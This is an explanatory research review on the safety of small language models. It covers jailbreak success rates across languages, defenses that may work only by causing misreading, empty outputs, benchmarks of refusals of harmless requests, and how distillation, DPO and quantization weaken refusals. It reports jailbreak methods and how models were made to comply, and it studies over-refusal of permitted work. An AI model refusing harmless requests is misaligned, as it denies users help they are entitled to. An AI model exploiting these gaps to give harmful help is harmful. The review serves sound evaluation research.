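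Yi and colleagues found both effects among small models. Translation lowered TinyLlama's rate and raised Phi-3's. A tester who used only the translated questions would conclude that TinyLlama was the safer model.

Wang and colleagues translated their 70 questions into six languages and tested all 59 models. Chinese and Italian have a lot of training text, Arabic and Korean a moderate amount, and Bengali and Swahili little.

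| Model | English | Chinese | Italian | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B Chat | 75.7% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.9% | 0% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 64.3% | 17.1% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | 14.3% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 25.7% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 12.9% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 18.6% | 31.4% | 0% | 8.6% |

StableLM and MobiLlama answer most harmful questions in English, so their 0% rates of harmful answers in Swahili cannot come from careful refusal training. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of ability in the language. None of the 59 models gave harmful answers to more than 20% of the Swahili questions.

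Gemma 2B officially supports only English, yet it gave harmful answers to twice as many questions in Arabic as in English. It had probably picked up some Arabic from its training text without learning to refuse in it. Gemma 3 270M did worst in Italian. Models like these may be least safe in languages they understand fairly well but in which they had little refusal training.

The exact rates are less certain than the English ones because judges can also struggle with unfamiliar languages. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one low-resource-language attack had a success rate of 92% to 100% on three models when scored with a keyword rule, but 0% to 6% when scored with a model judge.

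Studies of larger models disagree about how much of the problem comes from models failing to understand prompts. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and two larger open models never refused a prompt in Yoruba, although they refused many in English. Low rates of harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts well and still had a low attack success rate, so a model can be both competent and safe in a low-resource language.

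*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how often answers that a judge had labeled non-harmful were real refusals. Of 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, an automated check classified only 40% as real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. The remaining 8.5% looked at least partly harmful. Among commercial models and models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, real refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9%.

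*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) argues the opposite for jailbreaks that write a request in a different script, claiming that models can recover the meaning of the request but fail to act on it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found both problems in one set of models. One model understood harmful requests in African languages but did not refuse them, while Qwen 2.5 often switched languages and misclassified requests in Twi and Hausa. Each explanation may be right for different models or languages. A failure to understand is more likely for the weakest small models, because they follow long prompts poorly even in English.

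Researchers can separate safe responses from those that only look safe by giving the latter their own label. *AfriGuard* (2026) labels a response "incidental non-assistance" if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language, and does not count it as safe behavior. *TukaBench* (2026) reports incoherent and off-target responses alongside successful jailbreaks. Incoherent and off-target responses became more common in African languages even with harmless prompts, which is good evidence of a comprehension problem because those prompts don't call for evasion.

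*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids free text by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers, so poor grammar can't affect the result. This could reveal a preference that a weak model can't express. However, it doesn't measure what a user would receive, and a model that can't understand the question may still assign one answer a higher probability for irrelevant reasons.

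### A defense that can work by causing misreading

Some defenses may lower the attack success rate by making a model understand less. One is retokenization, which splits a prompt's words into unusual pieces. A tokenizer normally builds words by merging common pieces of text, and the version of retokenization in Wang and colleagues' survey skips a random 20% of these merges.

Changing how a prompt is split into tokens can stop an attack in two ways. It disrupts an optimized string, which depends on an exact sequence of tokens, while the question may remain clear. It may also make the model misread the question, as MobiLlama 1B did with "identity theft". The irrelevant response counts as a successful defense, though the model neither recognized nor refused the request.

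Retokenization needs only 8 megabytes of memory and 30 milliseconds per prompt, but the StableLM models still had attack success rates between 20% and 60% with it. We can't tell from the survey's figures how much of the overall improvement came from models misreading the prompts. To find out, researchers would have to count refusals and irrelevant responses separately, and apply the same defense to ordinary questions with known answers. If accuracy on those questions fell sharply, it would suggest that the defense works mainly by making the model worse at understanding prompts.

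SmoothLLM, which changes characters in several copies of the prompt, may also make responses look safe by making the prompt harder for the model to understand. In Yi and colleagues' test, it cut the success rate of nested-fiction attacks on TinyLlama from 40% to 0%. TinyLlama refuses few direct requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain all of this improvement.

### Empty outputs

A model can also return nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues gave ten models 94 prompt-injection prompts and found no harmful responses from six of them. Two of the six, Phi-3 3.8B and Mistral 7B, often produced an empty output instead of a refusal. The researchers call this silent non-response. They count it as safe but treat it as a separate failure, because the user gets no explanation and can't tell a refusal from a fault.

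They attribute the empty outputs to "hard safety gating", a block that probably takes effect before the model starts to write. Their definition of a refusal already includes this explanation, since it covers empty outputs caused by "internal safety blocking". They did not report how many outputs were empty, which tokens the models produced, or whether they had checked the chat templates.

Results from other studies count against a built-in block. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain harmful instructions in Maddula's test. In Wang and colleagues' survey, one method got harmful answers from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini on 87.1% of questions. These studies may have used different versions of the models, and a block could respond only to certain prompts. But a downloaded model usually consists of weights and a tokenizer, with no separate component that can stop a request before the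 model processes it. If there was such a block, it was more likely in the software running the model.

Jaiswal and colleagues' own jailbreak experiment suggests a more ordinary cause. They left out four of the ten models, including Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, because some configurations often failed to respond, timed out or were interrupted. They treated missing outputs in this experiment as a sign of instability, not safety. Qwen3 4B, which they kept, completed none of its 73 runs. Twelve timed out, and the results do not account for the other 61.

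Other studies have found several technical causes of missing answers:

- **A template error.** *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a test of how models handle false claims, found that some models expected a different chat format and produced instructions or system messages instead of an answer. Qwen3 4B was among the models more prone to this.
- **An exhausted output limit.** In *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark for much larger models, 86 of 90 empty or failed outputs had used the entire allowance of 65,536 tokens. A small model that reasons at length before answering could run out in the same way.
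- **A service error.** *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reclassified apparent refusals by a Claude model as errors from an overloaded server. The errors came back in about 0.5 seconds, compared with 2.2 to 5 seconds for real responses.

Empty outputs could still have a safety-related cause. *AdversaRiskQA* found that they were frequent on sensitive health topics, which suggests that the content of a prompt can matter. An output may also be empty because the model produces its end token immediately. Safety training could teach a model to do this in response to harmful requests, but a faulty template could also cause it by making the model treat its turn as already finished. An immediate end token is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

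The explanations predict different results, so a tester could tell them apart by logging every token, the reason generation stopped and the response time, and by adding harmless prompts of the same length and format.

| Possible cause | What the log should show | Effect on matched harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned silence | An end token straight away | Usually normal answers |
| Filter in the surrounding software | No tokens and a record of the block | Usually normal answers |
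| Template error | An end token straight away, or stray template text | Often empty or garbled too |
| Exhausted output limit | Many hidden tokens and a length limit as the reason for stopping | Empty if the model reasons too long |
| Crash, timeout or service error | An error message or an interrupted run | Failures regardless of harm |

The harmless prompts are the most important check, because if they also came back empty, safety training would be an unlikely cause. If correcting the template brought the answers back, the template would be the likely cause. Jaiswal and colleagues recorded response times, which could help identify exhausted limits and timeouts, but a fast empty output fits several of the explanations. Without the other checks, Phi-3's score of 0 out of 94 shows only that it produced no harmful text in that setup.

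## Refusing harmless requests

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program that has frozen. Because the question contains the words "how to kill", a model may refuse it as though it were about killing a person. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that when developers strengthen a model's refusals of toxic prompts, the model often starts to refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. The two large surveys of small models did not measure this error, so the evidence comes from other benchmarks, mostly run on larger models.

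### Questions that only sound dangerous

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that look dangerous on the surface, 25 for each of ten types.

| Type | What an example asks about |
|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | Buying a can of coke |
| Figures of speech | Making someone explode with laughter |
| Safe targets | Gutting a fish |
| Safe contexts | Building a weapon in Minecraft |
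| Definitions | What LSD is |
| Real discrimination, nonsensical group | Why white grapes shouldn't have children |
| Nonsensical discrimination, real group | Why gay people can't travel through time |
| History | The Trail of Tears |
| Public information | The birth date of Queen Elizabeth II |
| Fictional characters' private details | James Bond's social security number |

Another 200 questions are unsafe versions of the safe ones, with as few words changed as possible. For example, "a person" replaces "a Python process". Researchers can use the unsafe questions to detect models that answer everything.

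Röttger and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into three groups. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time. Full compliance doesn't require the answer to be accurate or even relevant, so a weak model can do well on the safe questions while giving useless answers.

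Mistral 7B, the smallest model tested, fully refused 0.8% of the safe questions and only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety raised full refusals of unsafe questions by 64 percentage points, to 87.5%, and of safe questions by about 9 points, to 9.6%. Partial refusals of safe questions also rose, from 0.8% to 9.2%.

XSTest has become easy for many newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well. But it can still show that an older small model refuses too much. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Think Before Refusal* that the chat version of the original Gemma 2B answered 48% of the safe questions and none of the unsafe ones.

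Si and colleagues then asked the models to reason about each request before responding. Gemma 2B's compliance rose to 54% on the safe questions and 1% on the unsafe ones. Gemma 7B's compliance on the safe questions rose more, from 52% to 68%. The smaller model may be less able to correct an initial misreading of a request by reasoning, but two models are too few to establish that.

### A larger and harder benchmark

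Writing such questions by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *OR-Bench* and produced 80,000 prompts. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and rewrite each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. Three large models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. Mistral 7B answered any prompt they flagged, and the prompt stayed in the set if the three models judged the answer harmless.

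A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Cui and colleagues also included 600 harmful prompts.

They estimated that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could still be harmful. The hard subset contains prompts that large models refuse, and its share is probably higher because models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. Some of the "false" refusals there may therefore be correct. Choosing prompts this way also makes the subset harder for those large models than for others.

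Among 32 models with at least 7 billion parameters, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). *OR-Bench* treats this as evidence of a trade-off in which most models become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found no sign, across 21 models, that models that refuse more harmless requests give less harmful help. False refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with harmful compliance (−0.032), whereas a trade-off should produce a strongly negative one. The estimate is imprecise because a sample of 21 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.41. Several models also almost never gave harmful help, which leaves little variation in harmful compliance to explain. Still, some models refuse far fewer harmless requests than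 others without giving more harmful help, so safety does not require a high false refusal rate.

### Why a 1-billion-parameter model can outscore a giant

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built more elaborate prompts for *FalseReject*. One model wrote requests that looked harmful but were not, and another assessed whether they were unsafe. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in a test pool refused. Human annotators then selected about 1,100 for the test set.

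Of the 29 models tested, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78.43% of these harmless prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B with only 56.28%. Some of the remaining responses were still useful, and the benchmark classifies them as safe partial compliance because they engage with the request while avoiding anything harmful. Including them raises the scores to 86.60% for the small model and 74.56% for the large one, so the models refused about 13% and 25% of the prompts outright.

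Either the 1B model is better at recognizing harmless requests, or it is less likely to refuse requests of any kind. Its responses to harmful requests help distinguish between these explanations.

| Model | Harmless FalseReject prompts answered | Plain harmful requests answered, in other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.4% | 2.0% to 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 91% |

Mistral 7B's high score is weak evidence of good judgment, because the model also answered nearly all harmful requests in Maddula's test, though the two studies may have used different versions of it. Llama 3.2 1B refused most harmful requests in all four studies that tested it, so it does distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, at least when the harmful ones are plain.

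The FalseReject prompts are elaborate, though, and Llama 3.2 1B may have answered some of them because it missed the details that made them look suspicious. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the model usually complied when attackers kept rewording a harmful request. A fairer test would pair each elaborate harmless prompt with an equally elaborate harmful one.

The scores also do not show that the small model is better calibrated than the large one. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Llama 3.1 405B refused 6.0% of the harmless prompts, while the 8B model refused 31.0%. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of size within the Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 series, and the 405B model's poor result in their test seems to depend partly on the prompts they chose.

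### Training a small model to tell the difference

The same study gives a clearer example of a model that seems well calibrated only because it rarely refuses. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 12,000 examples of either general instructions or step-by-step reasoning. For comparison, they added 1,300 FalseReject examples to each set. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that drew a useful response and the share of harmful AdvBench prompts that drew a safe response.

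| Base model | Training examples | Useful on harmless prompts | Safe on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| | General + FalseReject | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| | Reasoning | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| | Reasoning + FalseReject | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General | 66.4% | 99.2% |
| | General + FalseReject | 97.1% | 100% |
| | Reasoning | 88.0% | 43.3% |
| | Reasoning + FalseReject | 100% | 99.2% |
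| Gemma 2 2B | General | 69.6% | 99.8% |
| | General + FalseReject | 98.7% | 100% |
| | Reasoning | 94.4% | 29.2% |
| | Reasoning + FalseReject | 99.9% | 100% |

Gemma 2 2B trained only on reasoning examples refused very few harmless requests but handled harmful ones very poorly. A researcher who measured only false refusals would have chosen it over the version trained on general instructions, which handled almost every harmful prompt safely.

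The FalseReject examples improved both scores or left them nearly unchanged, so training against over-refusal doesn't have to weaken proper refusals. However, safe partial compliance counts as a success in both scores, so a model that gave a cautious and partly helpful answer to every request, harmful or harmless, would score 100% on both. This makes the near-perfect results less impressive. The FalseReject examples teach models to respond in a similar way, since each answer describes safe and unsafe readings of the request, helps with the safe one and warns about the other.

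FalseReject's test prompts come from the same process as its training prompts. The improvement was smaller on OR-Bench's hard subset. Adding FalseReject examples to Qwen2.5 7B's general instruction training raised the useful response rate from 65.5% to 99.2% on FalseReject's own test, and from 53.3% to 77.5% on the OR-Bench subset.

### When the refusal depends on a persona

A persona can also make a model refuse something harmless. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to answer as a person of a particular gender, race, religion or disability status. For each of 15 personas, they set three ordinary tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness, and rating its offensiveness. They varied the wording in nine ways and sampled combinations because testing all of them would have taken too long.

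On average, models refused 1.37% of the logic prompts, 5.64% of the politeness prompts and 14.68% of the offensiveness prompts. The offensiveness average is far higher than most models' refusal rates because two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, account for about 70% of it.

| Model | Offensiveness prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.12% |
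| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.20% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.80% |

Refusal rates depended more on which model was tested than on its size. Three Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters refused between 6% and 77% of harmless requests, and Gemma 2 9B refused more often than Gemma 2 27B. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor at comparable sizes. OR-Bench also found this increase, with Gemma 7B refusing 26.3% of the hard prompts and Gemma 2 9B refusing 80.0%.

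Persona-dependent refusal is a minor problem for the four small models in the study, with rates of 2.2% or less, but it is more serious for some larger ones. Gemma 2 9B refused almost no offensiveness prompts without a persona, so nearly all of its refusals came from the persona instruction. Averaged over all models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for Black personas and 4.24% for able-bodied ones. A user who mentions their race or religion to personalize an assistant could therefore get worse service.

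A model that rarely refuses these tasks may still over-refuse elsewhere. The original Gemma 2B refused almost none of the persona prompts, yet it failed to answer half of XSTest's safe questions in Si and colleagues' test. The researchers also identified refusals by matching typical phrases, which can miss refusals worded in less common ways.

### Words that trigger refusals

Röttger and colleagues suspected that over-refusal comes from lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measures how much individual words affect refusal in eight chat models. Six are small, from Qwen3.5 0.8B to Qwen3.5 4B, and include Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 4 E2B. The researchers collected at least ten responses to each prompt and counted how many contained an explicit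 refusal.

| Change to the prompt | Prompts used | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one influential word with a milder synonym | Harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused | Down 3 to 28 points across the eight models |
| Replace an uninfluential word | The same kind of prompts | At most 2 points either way |
| Add an unrelated harm-related word at the end | Harmful prompts that all eight models had answered | Up 10 to 49 points |
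| Add one of the ten most alarming words | Harmless prompts that Qwen3.5 4B almost never refused | Up 37 points, compared with neutral words |

The synonym test is the best evidence on over-refusal because it changes a request's wording but keeps its meaning. In the least affected model, substituting synonyms lowered the refusal rate by only 3 points, so most of that model's false refusals must have causes other than the replaced words.

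The effect of adding a word is harder to interpret because the word can change the request. When Qwen3.5 4B refused a harmless prompt with an alarming word attached, it treated that word as part of the request 98.6% of the time. A cautious response to a gardening question that ends in a slur, for example, is somewhat reasonable.

To study how harm-related words affect a model's hidden states, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita attached 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", to 96 prompts. They compared the hidden states just before the answer begins, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal for refusal in larger models. Different harm-related words shifted the hidden states in much the same direction.

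Pushing the hidden states along the direction raised refusals on unchanged prompts by 4 to 39 points, while pushing them equally hard in random directions had almost no effect. Pushing them the opposite way cut the refusals that followed an added word by 9 to 28 points. This is good evidence that the shift helps cause refusals, including in models small enough to run on a phone.

The researchers then used the direction to rank 71,583 words for Qwen3.5 4B. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked as the most alarming, above most words about weapons or hacking. They made similar rankings for the other seven models and checked all eight against the effects of 40 words on new prompts, finding rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.96. But the rankings differ between models, so a list of trigger words compiled for one would be a poor guide to another.

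Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita propose using the ranking to find words a model is too sensitive to. They also recommend that safety tests control for vocabulary, since a benchmark with more alarming words will produce more refusals even if its requests are no more harmful. Automatically softening users' prompts would be a poor fix because the same replacements also made models answer harmful requests more often.

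### The apology as a cause

The answers a model trains on are one likely source of its sensitivity to words. Many of these answers begin with a stock apology and then explain the refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, call the apology the refusal statement and the explanation the rationale. They suspected that because the same statement follows so many harmful requests, models learn to link it to surface features those requests share, such as particular words.

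To test this, they trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. Only the form of the answers to the harmful requests differed between models. The table shows the share of safe XSTest questions and of harmful MaliciousInstruct requests that each model answered.

| Training answers to harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B: safe / harmful | Mistral 7B: safe / harmful |
|---|---|---|
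| Statement, then rationale | 39% / 2% | 49% / 0% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% / 4% | 60% / 2% |
| Statement only | 48% / 2% | 56% / 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% / 6% | 75% / 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% / 5% | 83% / 8% |

Removing the statement raised compliance with safe questions by 32 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 26 in Mistral 7B. Even moving it to the end helped. Naming the act in the rationale, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than referring only to "this kind of behavior", probably because it directs the model toward the content of the request.

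The experiment changed only the form of the training answers, so it is strong evidence that this form affects false refusals. Kim and Kim mainly tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they report that the trend held at other sizes. However, their training sets were tiny, and commercial chat models usually also go through preference training, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

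They propose training on rationales alone. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained this way responds that doing so is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it can't help. It gives instructions when asked how to blow up a balloon. Harmful compliance rose slightly, from 2% to 6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0% to 6% in Mistral 7B. Across four harder sets of harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, average compliance hardly changed.

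The two explanations are compatible. Training on repeated apologies could teach a model to associate certain words with refusing, and those words would later push its hidden states toward a refusal. Researchers could test this by ranking the same vocabulary in two copies of a small model, one trained with refusal statements and one without. If the explanation is right, alarming words should have less effect on the copy trained without refusal statements.

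### One score for both errors

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first. The requests come from five evaluations, including versions of OR-Bench and FORTRESS. According to Scale Labs, every adversarial prompt in FORTRESS has a harmless counterpart.

The four invented models from the start of this report show the effect of the weighting. The scores below assume an ordinary average in which refusals count twice as much as answers, a ratio that is also invented.

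| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful | 82% | 88% | 84 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 |
| Produces only gibberish | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gibberish model had a perfect attack success rate and a perfect false refusal rate, but it comes last on the combined score because that score rewards actual refusals and answers. This makes a combined score especially useful for small models.

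With these weights, the program that refuses everything would still beat a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, which would score 63. Artificial Analysis favors refusals because the harms in its index are severe. Someone choosing a small model to answer everyday questions on a phone might reasonably weight the two errors differently, and would need both rates to do so.

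## Refusals weakened by distillation, preference training and compression

Kim and Kim changed how often a model refused by rewriting a few hundred training answers. Developers also alter models for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as teaching them to reason, making their answers more helpful or shrinking them to fit on a phone. Any of these changes can weaken a model's refusals before a user fine-tunes it.

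### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns only what those outputs demonstrate. If they are mostly solutions to mathematics and programming problems, they contain few refusals, and the student may learn to treat every request as a problem to solve.

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math models on reasoning text from its large model DeepSeek-R1, producing a widely used set of distilled models. Wang and colleagues found that the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 27.1% of direct requests, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so for 51.4%. The rates for ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters were 12.9% and 14.3%.

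The students write out their reasoning before they answer. Nearly all of this reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to figure out", followed by the harmful question and first thoughts about it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the students failed to recognize the malicious intent. The students might also have detected the harm internally but learned an opening that leads straight into the task. The reasoning text is consistent with both explanations.

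Surprisingly, the larger student did worse. The smaller one may have produced fewer usable answers, since most of its responses in Shaik and colleagues' HarmBench test were ambiguous or irrelevant.

Distillation doesn't have to weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues also tested two students with 1.5 billion parameters whose training included reasoning about safety. Averaged over all 12 methods, the attack success rate was 6.7% for STAR1-R1-Distill and 1.6% for RealSafe-R1, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's own student of that size. The survey had no harmless questions, so it didn't measure whether these two students refuse too much.

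The FalseReject experiment is better evidence that the training data matters, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the same base models on different data. Llama 3.2 1B handled most harmful prompts unsafely after training on reasoning examples alone. Adding FalseReject examples almost eliminated these unsafe responses.

Yi and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with a student model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Neither model is small, but the comparison shows where the student's refusals were weaker.

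| Test | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 student, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, average of five sets | 5.9% | 47.4% |
| Nested fiction | 6% | 44% |
| Optimized string | 16% | 42% |
| Translated question | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Evolved jailbreak text | 57% | 54% |
| Word drawn in characters | 18% | 3.9% |

The largest gaps are on direct requests and nested fiction, where Llama 3 8B rarely complied. The evolved jailbreak already worked on more than half of its prompts, so the model had fewer refusals to lose.

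This comparison doesn't prove that distillation removed any refusals. Llama 3 8B is a chat model with safety training. If DeepSeek started from a base model without that training, the student never had those refusals, and distillation failed to add them. Either way, a developer would need to include refusals in the training data.

Yi and colleagues also suspect that distillation weakened refusals in MobileLLaMA, which learned partly from Llama 2 and did badly on direct requests. They had no undistilled version to compare it with, so its weakness could equally come from missing safety training.

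### Preference training before release

Preference training can weaken refusals if the training pairs reward only helpfulness. For each pair of better and worse answers, DPO reduces this quantity:

*loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])*

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *p₀* is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The constant *β* scales the difference, and *σ* converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Making the worse answer ten times less likely reduces the loss by the same amount as making the better answer ten times more likely.

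The formula has no term for harm. If many of the worse answers are needless apologies in reply to harmless requests, training makes apologies less likely, and without harmful requests in the data, the model doesn't learn when an apology is still appropriate. Wang and colleagues suggest that general helpfulness data can suppress refusals in this way.

Researchers compared models released after supervised fine-tuning with versions that were also trained with DPO. The table shows how attack success rates changed in three of these pairs.

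| Model | Direct requests | Human-written templates | Template with optimized string | Crescendo | Average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2B | 18.6% → 45.7% | 36.0% → 54.3% | 65.7% → 80.0% | 47.1% → 47.1% | 41.7% → 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61.4% → 60.0% | 39.1% → 53.4% | 38.6% → 70.0% | 37.1% → 48.6% | 53.3% → 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41.4% → 51.4% | 38.9% → 58.0% | 35.7% → 67.1% | 44.3% → 32.9% | 55.7% → 62.7% |

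MiniCPM 2B gave harmful answers to 13 of the 70 direct requests before DPO and 32 after it, a difference too large to be chance. The first H2O-Danube model gave one fewer harmful answer after DPO, but it had refused so few requests before that its refusals could not have fallen much. H2O-Danube2 gave seven more, which could be chance.

The models with DPO often began to refuse with an apology and then complied, a pattern Wang and colleagues call "compliance drift". This only partly fits their explanation, because if DPO had mainly suppressed the words of a refusal, the apology should have disappeared. An apology followed by harmful help suggests that the model could still produce the opening of a refusal but had been trained to favor a full answer.

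The comparison can't establish that helpfulness data caused the change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even models in the same family can differ in undisclosed ways, including training data and methods. DPO may also have made the models better at following long templates, which would explain some of the increases even if refusals hadn't weakened.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) itself is unlikely to be what weakens refusals, because Microsoft used it to train Phi-4-mini, which gave harmful answers to only 14.3% of direct requests. To test whether a lack of safety pairs is the cause, researchers could train two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same helpfulness pairs and add safety pairs for only one copy. They would also need to ask both copies harmless questions, to check that the safety pairs hadn't just made the model refuse more of everything.

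### Why studies of quantization disagree

Most people who run a model on a phone or laptop use a quantized copy, often with 4 bits per weight. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. Simple rounding picks the nearest value. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose values that better preserve the model's behavior. The program llama.cpp has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M.

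Researchers disagree about how quantization affects refusals. Yi and colleagues found no clear harm in quantized versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Wang and colleagues found slight improvements across the Qwen2.5 series. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reported losses that depended on the model and quantization method. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reported some very large losses.

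| Study | Models | Methods | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | AWQ; GPTQ at 4 and 8 bits | Llama Guard 3, 8B | No clear loss under jailbreaks |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 series | AWQ; GPTQ at 4 and 8 bits | HarmBench classifier, 13B | Slight gains, largest with AWQ (attack success rate down 15.9%) |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Four methods at 4 or 2 bits | Gemma 2 27B, with human labels for some versions | Mostly losses, up to 14.7 points |
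| Kadadekar | Six, from 1 to 7 billion parameters | AWQ, GPTQ and six llama.cpp formats | Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4 | Losses of up to 68 points with GPTQ, almost none with Q4_K_M |

The two studies that found no harm tested only Qwen2.5 models, so they provide no evidence about Llama or Phi. They also relied mainly on jailbreaks, which can fail because a damaged model no longer follows them. Wang and colleagues propose that quantization compresses a model's activations (its intermediate results), which filters out noise that attacks exploit. But AWQ and GPTQ reduce the precision of the weights, not the activations, so this explanation needs more evidence.

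Kharinaev and colleagues built OpenSafetyMini by using GPT-4o and a manual review to select 1,067 challenging questions from XSafety, an existing benchmark. Their study grew to cover 66 quantized variants. The figures below, from an earlier version with two larger models, show the share of responses judged safe.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
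| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest quantization method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a developer can't assume that a method that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

Five linguists also labeled responses from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When the model was compressed to 2 bits with QUIP#, unsafe responses rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, while gibberish and repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The increase in unsafe responses therefore accounted for only about half of the fall in safe ones.

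Four of the six models Kadadekar tested are small. Quantizing Llama 3.2 1B lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 62 percentage points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 23 and 21 points. Phi-2's refusal rate fell by 55 points with GPTQ. The quality of the models' ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the problem.

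The size of these losses is uncertain. When Kadadekar used a model judge, the largest change for any model was 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. One quality score for Llama 3.2 1B also rose by more than 8 points, which is unexpected when weights are made less precise. The AWQ, GPTQ and llama.cpp versions ran in different software, so differences in prompt formatting may account for part of the change.

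The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B conflict. Yi and colleagues found its AWQ and GPTQ versions about as safe as the original, whereas Kadadekar found that both quality and safety collapsed. The studies used different prompts, and they may also have used different quantized copies, because two people can apply the same method to the same model and produce different weights.

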